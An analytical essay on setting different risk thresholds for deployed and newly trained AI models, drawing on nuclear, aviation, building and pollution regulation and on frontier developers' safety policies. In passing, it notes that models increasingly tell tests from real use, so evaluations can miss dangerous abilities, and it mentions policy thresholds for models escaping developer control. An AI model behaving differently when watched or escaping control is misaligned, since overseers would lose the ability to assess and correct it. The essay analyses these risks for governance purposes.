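# Different Evaluation Thresholds for AI Systems Already in Use and for New Ones

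## What it means to set two levels

A two-level standard is a rule with one limit for things already in use and another for new ones. Regulators wrote such rules for buildings, factories and vehicles long before they had to consider artificial intelligence. In AI, a regulator or developer sets two levels when it accepts one amount of dangerous ability or risk from a system the public can already use and a different amount from a newly trained one. These systems are mostly general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Almost a billion people use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts.

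A developer usually keeps older models in service while it trains their successors, and its tests improve in the meantime. Eventually a new test reveals the same worrying ability in an older model and its successor, and someone has to decide whether to respond the same way to both.

### A model from training to retirement

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this run a learning procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training follows: developers refine the raw model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, and they alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specification. Next they join the model to other parts, such as a chat window,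 web access and filters, and so turn a model into a system. (GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system.)

The company may first deploy the system to its own staff, and may never release it more widely. If it does release the system to outsiders, it can give them access through an interface on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall the weights once they are published. After release, the company monitors the system, updates it and eventually retires it.

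*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's output in a specific context, under specific constraints and usually for a specific purpose. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set out when or how often the company would evaluate its models, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

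During training, evaluators want to know which abilities the model is about to gain. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators identify lesser abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, test for them, and stop development if the model shows them. This works only if the time between the model gaining a lesser ability and gaining the dangerous one is long enough to include a scheduled test. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way at present to show that it is.

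Evaluators test a frozen copy of a model before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights do not change while people use the model, so the test result stays valid until the next update, which needs its own test. A model that kept learning from its users would break this sequence. After six months, the public would be using weights that nobody had tested, and it would be hard to tell a system in use from a new one. According to the essay, the leading models will not learn this way for some time.

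An AI system may need to be tested again after release even if its weights have not changed. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026), part of a framework for criminal justice agencies that use AI, lists events besides updates that should prompt reassessment: new uses or populations, unexpected errors, signs of bias, and changes in the law. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly assumes that an AI system has no "final version" to validate, and it extends risk management until the system is retired.

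The value of a pre-release score is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that a model in service is usually part of a chain of other models, data sources and human decisions, and evaluators who test it alone before release see little of that chain.

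### Thresholds, safeguards and the two levels

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a stated safeguard or restriction becomes mandatory. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold for the same worry would be based on what the model can do in a test, such as write code that spreads through a company's network without setting off standard security software.

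A model's risk depends not only on its capability but also on how many people can access it, what safeguards limit its dangerous uses, and how well the likely victims can defend themselves. Two equally capable models can therefore pose different risks, and the risk from an unchanged model can grow over time. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly define how much risk is too much, but risk is harder to measure than capability. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on capability.

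Gekker and colleagues say a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond to a real threat, and that experts who look at the result should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They also want people to debate the level while they design the test, before the results are in. This matters more when there are two levels, because anyone who picks the level for existing systems after seeing an existing system's score can pick one that it passes.

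A safeguard is any measure that makes a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, put filters and identity checks around it, or protect its weights from theft. Most safeguards leave the underlying ability unchanged.

The remediation level is the level of risk or capability at which the owner of a system already in use must fix, restrict or withdraw it. The design level, usually stricter, is the one a new system must meet before release. No AI law or developer's framework appears to pair these terms, which come from engineering and environmental practice. The closest model is the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 21 February 1990 on the protection of the public*, which deals with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses. The Commission set a "reference level" above which people should consider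 remedial action in existing buildings, and a "design level" half as high for future ones. It justified the difference on the grounds that design and construction could prevent the problem in new houses.

"Remediation level" also has a narrower meaning, which can mislead. The Washington State Legislature's *Development of cleanup action alternatives that include remediation levels*, a regulation on contaminated land, gives the example of a site with a clean-up level of 20 parts per million and a remediation level of 100. All soil above 20 requires action. The remediation level only determines the method, with soil above 100 treated and soil between 20 and 100 sent to a landfill. For an AI system, the remediation level corresponds to the clean-up level in this example.

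Setting two levels is optional. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix I* (2026) has agencies assess a system they already run as if for the first time, by asking, "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" An agency that follows it holds old and new systems to the same level, but still has to decide what to do with an old system that fails.

### Age, stage and restart

Suppose a company released a model called Larch 4 fourteen months ago, and two million people now use it through a public website. Its successor, Larch 5, is still in training on locked servers that only thirty engineers can access. Testers give both models the same fifty tasks, which involve breaking into simulated computer networks, and each model completes thirty.

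Larch 4 had managed only eighteen at its release. Its weights have not changed since, but the testers have learned to give it better tools. Such a late jump is plausible. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a task if they fail to draw out its full ability.

Suppose a rule sets two limits, 25 tasks and 35 tasks. If a model exceeds the limit that applies to it, the company must add a specified safeguard before continuing.

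**A rule by age** applies the limit of 35 to systems released before a cut-off date and the limit of 25 to later ones. Larch 4 can stay in use as it is, but Larch 5, which has the same score, cannot be released until the company adds the safeguard. Rules by age are usually stricter on new systems, and some exempt old ones altogether. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the EU's AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the cut-off from its main obligations unless someone substantially modifies their design. A clause like that would give Larch 4's owner a reason not to overhaul it, even if an overhaul would make it safer.

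**A rule by stage** can use the same two numbers and ignore dates. If the limit is 35 for a model in training and 25 for a model that the public can use, Larch 5 may continue training, but the company will need the safeguard before release. Larch 4 is now over its limit, because it is public and scores above 25. The decision about Larch 4 has reversed, although its score and the two limits are the same as before.

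Rules that differ by stage are usually stricter on release than on continued training. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, required safeguards before deployment for a model at "High" capability, and during development as well for one at "Critical". Expert participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different decisions, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards, a pause in development or permission to deploy, may need different thresholds. A release limit applies to systems already in use only if it stays in force after release. If the company checks the limit only on release day, Larch 4, which passed with its eighteen, is not checked against it again.

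**Stopping and restarting** raise a separate problem under either kind of rule. The trigger bar is the finding that forces a pause, and the resumption bar is the evidence the company must produce before work or service restarts. Suppose a score of 30 forces a pause, and the company takes Larch 4 offline and halts the training of Larch 5. If any score below 30 were enough to restart, a lucky repeat run at 29 would restart both with nothing repaired. A company that fixed the problem with filters and identity checks might still be unable to restart, because those measures don't lower the bare model's score.

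So the resumption bar probably has to require evidence about safeguards, and that evidence differs between the two models. For Larch 4, it might show that outside testers using the public website cannot get help with an intrusion. For Larch 5, it might show that thieves cannot access the weights and that the model cannot reach the open internet from its servers.

The August 2026 Alignment Forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* criticises how OpenAI set its condition for continuing development. Under the company's framework, a finding of "Critical" ability in cyberattack was the trigger for halting development. To continue, OpenAI had to specify safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard". According to the post, the company had never published that standard, so even if its safety committee followed the whole procedure correctly, outsiders would not learn what had counted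 as enough.

### Which system deserves the stricter rule

Larch 4 reaches two million people today. If thirty completed intrusions indicate danger, those people and their neighbours on the network already face it. Larch 5 can hurt outsiders only indirectly, for instance if someone steals it, it breaks out of its servers, or one of the thirty engineers misuses it. On this view, the deployed system should face the stricter rule because it exposes more people to harm. A regulator who agrees would set the remediation level at or below the design level, the reverse of the radon arrangement.

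The opposite intuition starts from the fact that the company can still change Larch 5's training or release plan without disrupting any customers, whereas other firms have already built products on Larch 4. Larch 5 is also less well understood. A developer can find out what a new model can do only by testing it, and even testing sometimes fails to show this, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. Another month of training might also take a mid-training score to forty. Larch 4 has been in real use for fourteen months, which can reveal failures that tests miss.

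The strength of each argument depends a good deal on the release condition, meaning how the company has made the model available. The argument from cost is strongest for a house, whose foundations are already laid. But a company that runs Larch 4 on its own servers can add a filter in days, so the old model may cost little more to fix than the new one. If the company had published the weights instead, a remediation level would have almost no effect, and the design level would have to provide nearly all the protection. The argument from ignorance also has a weakness, since Larch 4 was available to two million users for more than a year before anyone found out that it could complete thirty of the tasks rather than eighteen.

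## Two-level standards before AI

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, buildings and air pollution all faced the question that Larch 4 and Larch 5 raise, and all of them set the stricter threshold for anything new. Their main reason was that designing safety in costs less than adding it later. They differed in how they treated what already existed. Some owners were given a weaker target and others a deadline, while American air-pollution law required little of the owners of many old power stations.

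### Nuclear reactors

The worst accidents at nuclear power stations begin when a reactor's core overheats and its fuel starts to fail. Engineers estimate how often this will happen by working out how equipment could fail and operators could make mistakes, then adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that end in a damaged core.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave targets for the frequency of severe core damage in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). The target for existing plants was less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. For future plants, the group thought that no more than once in 100,000 years was achievable. The figure for existing plants was already familiar, and slides from the Bern University of Applied Sciences list it as appearing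 in a 1982 document of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With 400 reactors in the world, the target for existing plants would allow one damaged core about every 25 years, and the target for future plants would allow one about every 250 years.

The group expected the tenfold improvement to come from design. Engineers designing a new plant can plan for several failures at once, simplify the plant and make more use of passive features, which work without outside power. But an old plant could make up some of the difference. According to the IAEA report, emergency measures to limit an accident could cut the probability of a large radioactive release by a factor of at least ten. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage might therefore have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release, the event that most threatens people nearby, without any change to the reactor itself.

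The group also expected a plant built to earlier standards to shut down if it had critical deficiencies that nobody could remove or compensate for. The report's advice did not bind any government, and the IAEA's board never adopted the report.

In its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a Basic Safety Level and a stricter Basic Safety Objective for each kind of risk. For the risk that an accident kills a particular person outside the site, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million a year. A new facility should at least meet the level. If its risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Once the risk is below the objective, inspectors normally stop asking for further reductions, although the operator's legal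 duty continues.

Neither British figure depends directly on a plant's age, but age affects the cost test. A thicker wall may add little to the price of a new building, while the cost of adding one to a forty-year-old building may be out of all proportion to the safety it adds. The same rule can therefore leave an old plant and a new one at different levels of risk.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may generally impose a change on an existing nuclear plant only if it shows that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs (the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109). A company that applies to build a new plant does not have this protection from the latest requirements.

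The commission can skip the cost test when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or to make a plant comply with rules that already bind it. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it left room for the commission to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The commission reissued the rule the following year without that ambiguity. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, it used the adequate protection exception to order American plants to prepare portable equipment that could keep reactors cool after a total loss of power. In effect, old plants must meet a minimum standard regardless of cost, and the regulator must justify any new requirement above it.

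### Aircraft with a known defect

The nuclear targets allow an old plant to run at a higher risk for the rest of its life. European aviation guidance also allows a higher risk in aircraft already in service, but only for a limited time.

The design target comes from AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on large aeroplanes. Each catastrophic failure condition, which usually means one that would cause the loss of the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The agency bases this number on past experience, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by aircraft systems. A new design should do no worse, which allows one accident in ten million hours from all its systems together. The agency then assumed, arbitrarily by its own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred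 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

Now suppose that engineers discover a faulty valve in an aircraft type that airlines already fly, and estimate that it will cause a crash once in ten million hours. That is a hundred times the design figure for a single failure. Grounding every aircraft immediately would remove the risk, but spare parts and mechanics are limited and the chance of a crash next week is tiny. The agency's guidance on correcting defects, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), suggests how long the repair campaign may take:

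| Chance of a crash from the defect, per flight hour | Average time to repair the affected aircraft | For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 25 million | 3,750 flight hours | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 flight hours | 6 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 flight hours | about 18 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 flight hours | long enough to return to base |

In every row, the risk per hour multiplied by the permitted time is about 1.5 in 10,000. This is the extra risk that one aircraft may carry from the defect before it is repaired. If the risk per hour doubles, the permitted time halves.

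Operators are supposed to reduce the risk in the meantime with inspections, crew drills or limits on routes, and to use the table for whatever risk remains. They must also assign the risk to the aircraft that may have the defect, rather than average it over aircraft that don't. The guidance also considers the affected fleet as a whole, because 500 aircraft that each have a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of crashing add up to a 7.5% chance of a crash somewhere.

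### Old buildings and earthquakes

Fixing an old brick building may require new walls, which is harder than replacing a defective valve. New Zealand has had one of the simplest two-level rules for buildings, but is now giving it up.

In New Zealand, engineers rate an existing building as a percentage of the New Building Standard, which is roughly the earthquake performance the law requires of a new building on the same site. A building that scores below 34% counts as "earthquake-prone", and its owner has to act by a deadline. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) runs the scheme, and its report *Progress towards identifying potential earthquake-prone buildings 2025* (2025) defines remediation as strengthening the building to at least 34% or demolishing the dangerous parts.

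The threshold that triggers the work is therefore also the level the work must reach. The New Zealand Parliament's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Act 2016* (2016) defines the required work as whatever ensures that the building is no longer earthquake-prone, so the owner of a building at 30% can stop at 34%. Parliament also fixed the version of the code used in ratings. According to MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system and seismic risk management review* (2025), ratings compare a building with the code as it stood on 1 July 2017, so later improvements in the code for new buildings do not raise the requirement for old ones.

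By 2025 owners had remediated about 1,500 buildings, but MBIE found serious problems with the percentage ratings. They depended heavily on the individual engineer's assumptions and judgement. Many people misunderstood what a rating meant, and some owners emptied or strengthened buildings out of proportion to the danger. The government added in the National Party's *Earthquake-prone building system refocused* (2025) that a building's weakest part decided its rating, so one small defect could make the whole building earthquake-prone.

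The review compared four options, with estimates by the engineering firm Beca for six places. Abolishing the scheme would save owners about NZ$7.9 billion but give up all the safety benefits. Concentrating on the most dangerous types of building would save $5.3 billion and raise the ratio of benefits to costs by 22 to 43% compared with the existing scheme. MBIE called these results indicative only, partly because Beca had assumed that every owner would otherwise comply, which was unlikely.

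Parliament passed a version of this targeted option unanimously in September 2026. Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026) reported that Parliament expected about half of the listed buildings to leave the scheme, and News Wire's *Thousands of New Zealand buildings no longer need earthquake strengthening* (2026) put the number at about 2,900. In the New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026), the minister responsible argued that the cost of repairs threatened to leave buildings derelict. An expensive remediation level can fail even if the engineering behind it is sound, because owners may neither repair nor replace their buildings.

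The law received royal assent on 25 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Four Reforms Reshaping The New Zealand Property Law Landscape* (2026). The scheme no longer covers Auckland and other areas of low earthquake risk, and the remaining changes take effect on 1 July 2027. From then on, the scheme will mainly cover unreinforced masonry buildings (brick or stone without steel) and tall buildings of concrete or other heavy materials, in areas of medium or high risk.

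The New Zealand Government's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, replaced the percentage with specified work. Depending on its type and location, a building would need a secured façade, a retrofit aimed at particular weaknesses, a full retrofit or no work. Councils could extend deadlines by up to 15 years. Once an owner had fixed a building, or a council had found it not to be earthquake-prone, nobody could list it again. This gives owners certainty, but new evidence about such a building would not bring it back into the scheme. The Cabinet Economic Policy Committee's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026) records that ministers considered amendments in June 2026, so the Act may differ on such details.

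Even before the reform, 34% was low by international standards. In *Analysis of seismic risk mitigation programmes in overseas jurisdictions*, Filippova, Hopkins and Ingham (2025) report that strengthened buildings usually have to reach about 80% of the current code in Taiwan and 75% in California, though they warn that such comparisons are difficult. In Taiwan and Japan, the higher level appears to lead owners to demolish a significant number of buildings instead of strengthening them.

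California also shows how long existing hazards can remain after new ones are banned. The state prohibited new buildings of unreinforced masonry after an earthquake in 1933, but Los Angeles did not order owners to strengthen existing ones until 1981, after eight years of studies, drafts and hearings. A 1986 state law then required local governments in the most dangerous zone to list such buildings and choose a programme for dealing with them. By 2006, owners had strengthened 70% of the listed buildings and demolished another 17% in cities that made the work compulsory. In cities that only notified owners or asked them to act voluntarily, owners had strengthened or demolished between 13% and 25%. Cities chose their own approach, so some of this large gap may reflect local politics and money. Los Angeles also divided the work into stages, giving owners who installed wall anchors within the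 first year more time to complete the full retrofit.

A regulator can also keep the pass mark and make the test easier. The University of California's *UC Seismic Program Guidelines* have engineers check an existing building against two levels of shaking, expected at its site about once in 225 years and once in 975 years. For a new building, the figures are 475 and 2,475 years, so the existing building has to meet the same performance criteria only in a weaker earthquake. If engineers find that a building is an immediate danger even without an earthquake, because it may not support its own weight and contents, the occupants should leave until it is repaired.

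### Power stations, cars and the cost of replacing them

In the examples so far, owners of old reactors, aircraft and buildings have had to take some action. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 put much more of the burden on new plants. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national emission standards for new factories and power stations. These standards also applied to existing plants if their owners modified them in ways that increased pollution. From 1971, a large new coal-fired unit could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in its fuel. Older units were subject to state plans for local air quality, which were often much looser. In 1979 the EPA tightened the rules for new coal units, and in practice most of them needed scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

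In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the Harvard economist Robert Stavins discussed the reasons for setting stricter pollution standards for new plants than for existing ones. In the short run, it is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one. It also seems unfair to change the rules for people who have already invested, and existing plants, unlike unbuilt ones, have owners who can lobby. But stricter standards make new plants more expensive, which encourages firms to keep their old ones. If the old plants are dirty enough, Stavins argued, pollution can end up higher than with no rule at all.

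In *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), Howard Gruenspecht described how stricter emission standards for new cars can delay the replacement of old ones. The standards raise the price of new cars, so some drivers keep the cars they have, used cars become more valuable, and fewer are scrapped. Gruenspecht's simulations suggested that a tighter standard could increase total emissions in the short run, before enough clean cars had replaced dirty ones. Economists now call this the Gruenspecht effect.

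Later studies mostly confirm that owners delay replacement but give less support to the fear that this raises pollution. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, followed 44 American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They simultaneously estimated how regulation affected the age of a utility's plants and how age affected its emissions. Regulation made the plants about three years older on average, but the effect of age on sulphur dioxide emissions was not statistically significant. The period is hard to study because growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, which gave utilities another reason to postpone new plants.

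Owners also avoid improving an old plant if the improvement would end its exemption. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) studied manufacturing plants in New York State during the 1980s. It found that the review required for new and modified plants discouraged owners from modifying existing ones, and found no sign that it hastened the closure of dirty plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) studied coal-fired power stations around the time the EPA began suing companies for modifying old plants without a permit. It found some evidence that the plants most exposed to enforcement cut their capital spending, but no discernible effect on emissions.

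The clearest estimate of the effect's overall size comes from research on cars' fuel economy rather than their exhaust gases. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) used American data on prices and registrations to estimate how owners respond when a used car gains value. A 1% rise in value reduced scrapping by about 0.7%. In their model of fuel-economy standards, this response kept old cars on the road and eliminated between 13% and 16% of the expected fuel savings, leaving most of the savings intact. These studies give good reason to expect delay and neglected upgrades under a rule that sets standards by age, but they are only weak evidence that the rule will do more harm than good.

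### Which reasons carry over to AI models

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite two proposals from 2025 that adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation for AI. They also warn that emerging safety practices for the most advanced models often diverge from established risk management, so it matters which parts of the older practice a regulator copies.

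Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving an old system alone when the company runs the model on its own servers, as with Larch 4. Removing a dangerous ability from the weights may require new training and may not fully succeed, but the company can leave the model unchanged and add protection around it, as the nuclear advisory group suggested for old reactors. The remaining cost falls mostly on customers whose products depend on the model's present behaviour, which justifies some notice before a change, but hardly years of it.

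Stavins's point about fairness to existing investors is also somewhat weaker for AI. A power station needs decades to earn back its cost, while a developer typically replaces a model within months or a few years. For the same reason, deadlines from other fields would be far too long. A 15-year extension, long even for a building, would amount to a permanent exemption for an AI model, and even a two-year grace period could outlast the model.

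The aviation table fits this better because the permitted time depends on the risk. If a new test shows that a deployed model has a moderately worrying ability, its owner might get weeks to add a safeguard, and if the ability is severe, only hours. A fix can also reach every user of a hosted model at once, whereas mechanics have to visit each aircraft. The difficulty is in the risk estimate. A valve fails at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure. People who misuse an AI model look for its weaknesses deliberately and tell each other what they find, so the danger can rise overnight, and a deadline based on last month's rate of misuse could be much too generous. (The formula for choosing levels has to deal with this uncertainty.)

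The evidence from air pollution needs even more care, because an old power station is usually dirtier than a new one, while an old AI model is usually less capable than its successor. If a strict design level delays the successor and people keep using the old model, the danger may fall. It may also rise, if the old model has weak safeguards or if newer ones are better at refusing harmful requests. The Gruenspecht effect could therefore be a fault or an advantage of a two-level rule for AI, depending on whether capability or safeguards account for more of the risk. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. I expect it to be brief, since customers tend to leave a model once a clearly better one is available elsewhere.

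The finding about modifications probably applies more directly to AI, because the EU's exemption for older high-risk systems creates the same disincentive. A regulator who wants safer old models would have to let owners add safeguards without losing the exemption. AI developers could also evade the rules in this way.

Published model weights fit none of the four cases. A regulator can shut a reactor, ground an aircraft, close a building or refuse a factory its permit, because each is in a known place with a known owner. Copies of a model's weights may be on thousands of private computers, and unlike old cars they never wear out. The developer therefore has to decide before publication whether the risk over the weights' whole lifetime is acceptable, including the risk from abilities that people will only learn to draw out later.

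## Developers' rules for release and for continued training

In September 2023, AI developers began publishing rules for releasing models and continuing to train them. The rules are voluntary. In most of them, the company promises certain safeguards before it trains a dangerous model further and others before it releases the model. Over the next three years the companies rewrote their rules several times, not always in the same direction. They have paid much less attention to models that the public already uses.

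### The first two policies

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these documents, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A model's level depends on its abilities, and higher levels require stricter precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its latest model, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

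Each level came with two sets of precautions. Containment measures dealt with the danger of possessing a model, since someone might steal it or it might escape, and they determined when Anthropic could train a model or continue training it. Deployment measures dealt with the danger of people using the model. At level 3, containment required security strong enough that ordinary criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a government could do so only at significant expense. Deployment required intensive testing by experts trying to make the model cause harm, and Anthropic would deploy the model only if this testing found no risk of catastrophe. The deployment measures also covered use by Anthropic's own staff, which therefore counted as deployment rather than as part of training.

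Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the precautions for the next level. It wrote that the commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude", and the policy provided for continued service to existing customers in a safety emergency. So if a late test had revealed a jump in Claude 2's abilities, like Larch 4's rise from eighteen tasks to thirty, the policy would have allowed Anthropic to keep the model running for people who already depended on it.

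Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set two limits on a single scale. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. In cyberattack, a model rated medium would at least double an attacker's speed at important tasks. A model rated high could find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems by itself, and one rated critical could find weaknesses of every severity in all software by itself.

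OpenAI gave each model two ratings in every category, one without safeguards and one with them. The rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights. The rating with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model or develop it further. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed," OpenAI wrote, while a model rated high or below could be developed further. A model rated high could therefore stay in training but could not be deployed. Section 1 applied the same rule to Larch 5, but with limits of 25 and 35 tasks instead of named ratings. A rating above the limit in one category was enough to stop a model. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests during training whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

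OpenAI illustrated the rule with two invented cases. In one, its staff discover a much better way of prompting models and then forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cyberattack within six months. OpenAI halts the training until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at high or below. The technique would presumably also work on models OpenAI had already released, perhaps pushing one of them above medium, but the example deals only with the model in training.

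The framework also had a technical weakness. OpenAI measured the effect of its safeguards by rerunning the same ability tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such a test, but the low score shows little about how hard it would be for a determined attacker to get around the refusals. OpenAI called the method flawed and abandoned it in the next version of the framework.

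### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four ratings to two thresholds, because no decisions had depended on "low" and "medium". A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens a route with no real precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

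OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development too for models that reach Critical (see section 1). It also applies security controls during development at High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The consequences of reaching the High level depend on the category. A model that reaches it in biology or chemistry needs protection against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misaligned behaviour, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large numbers of staff start using it. In self-improvement, High requires only the security controls. The 2025 version thus has a partial rule for internal deployment, between the rules for training and release, but it applies mainly to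 models that are good at cyberattack.

OpenAI's framework applies again to a model already on the market if a change makes the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable. Such a change could be letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, or adding significant new features. The framework also covers an updated model whose abilities have grown unexpectedly. These provisions work much like a legal rule on substantial modification.

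They would probably not catch Larch 4, because its weights and terms of use are the same as at release and only the testers' tools have improved. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of problem. It treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has promised to reassess its evaluations as testing techniques improve. It will also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and it has a fast track for urgent changes in its understanding of a model's safety. But it has set only a design level, and no remediation level for models it has already released.

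The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague". Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that the post says could apply to a model at any dangerous level. An appendix to the framework lists ways to judge safeguards, such as how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), but OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and sets no pass marks. The criticism seems right to me because the High standard is almost as hard for an outsider to check as the missing Critical standard discussed in section 1.

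People inside the company settle the matter case by case. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Management can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels". In the passages that METR quotes from version 3.0, these are levels at which, without protective measures, models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The laboratory identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities the model would need for each. Some levels concern misuse, and others concern models that speed up AI research or escape their developers' control.

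Like Anthropic in 2023, Google DeepMind separates security measures from deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and they matter from the first weeks of training because even a partly trained model can be stolen. Once the model has users, deployment measures limit what they can do with it. Google DeepMind also assesses how much a model helps with chemical and biological weapons compared with a baseline without generative AI, so a dangerous release by another company would not raise the threshold at which Google DeepMind has to act.

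If a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, Meta says "we will stop development". At the high threshold, which is lower, Meta can keep working on the model but does not release it. Meta bases its thresholds on specific catastrophe scenarios, such as a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex laboratory work in biology. The critical threshold depends on how far the model would uniquely enable such a scenario, and the lower ones depend on how much it would help bring the scenario about.

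Meta has published the weights of many of its models. A rule that varies by a model's stage suits models released this way better than hosted ones, because a threshold for requiring remediation could do almost nothing after release.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which followed in April, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

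Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them.

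This was a large change of principle. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic had refused to take other companies' models into account when judging its own, saying that the existence of dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

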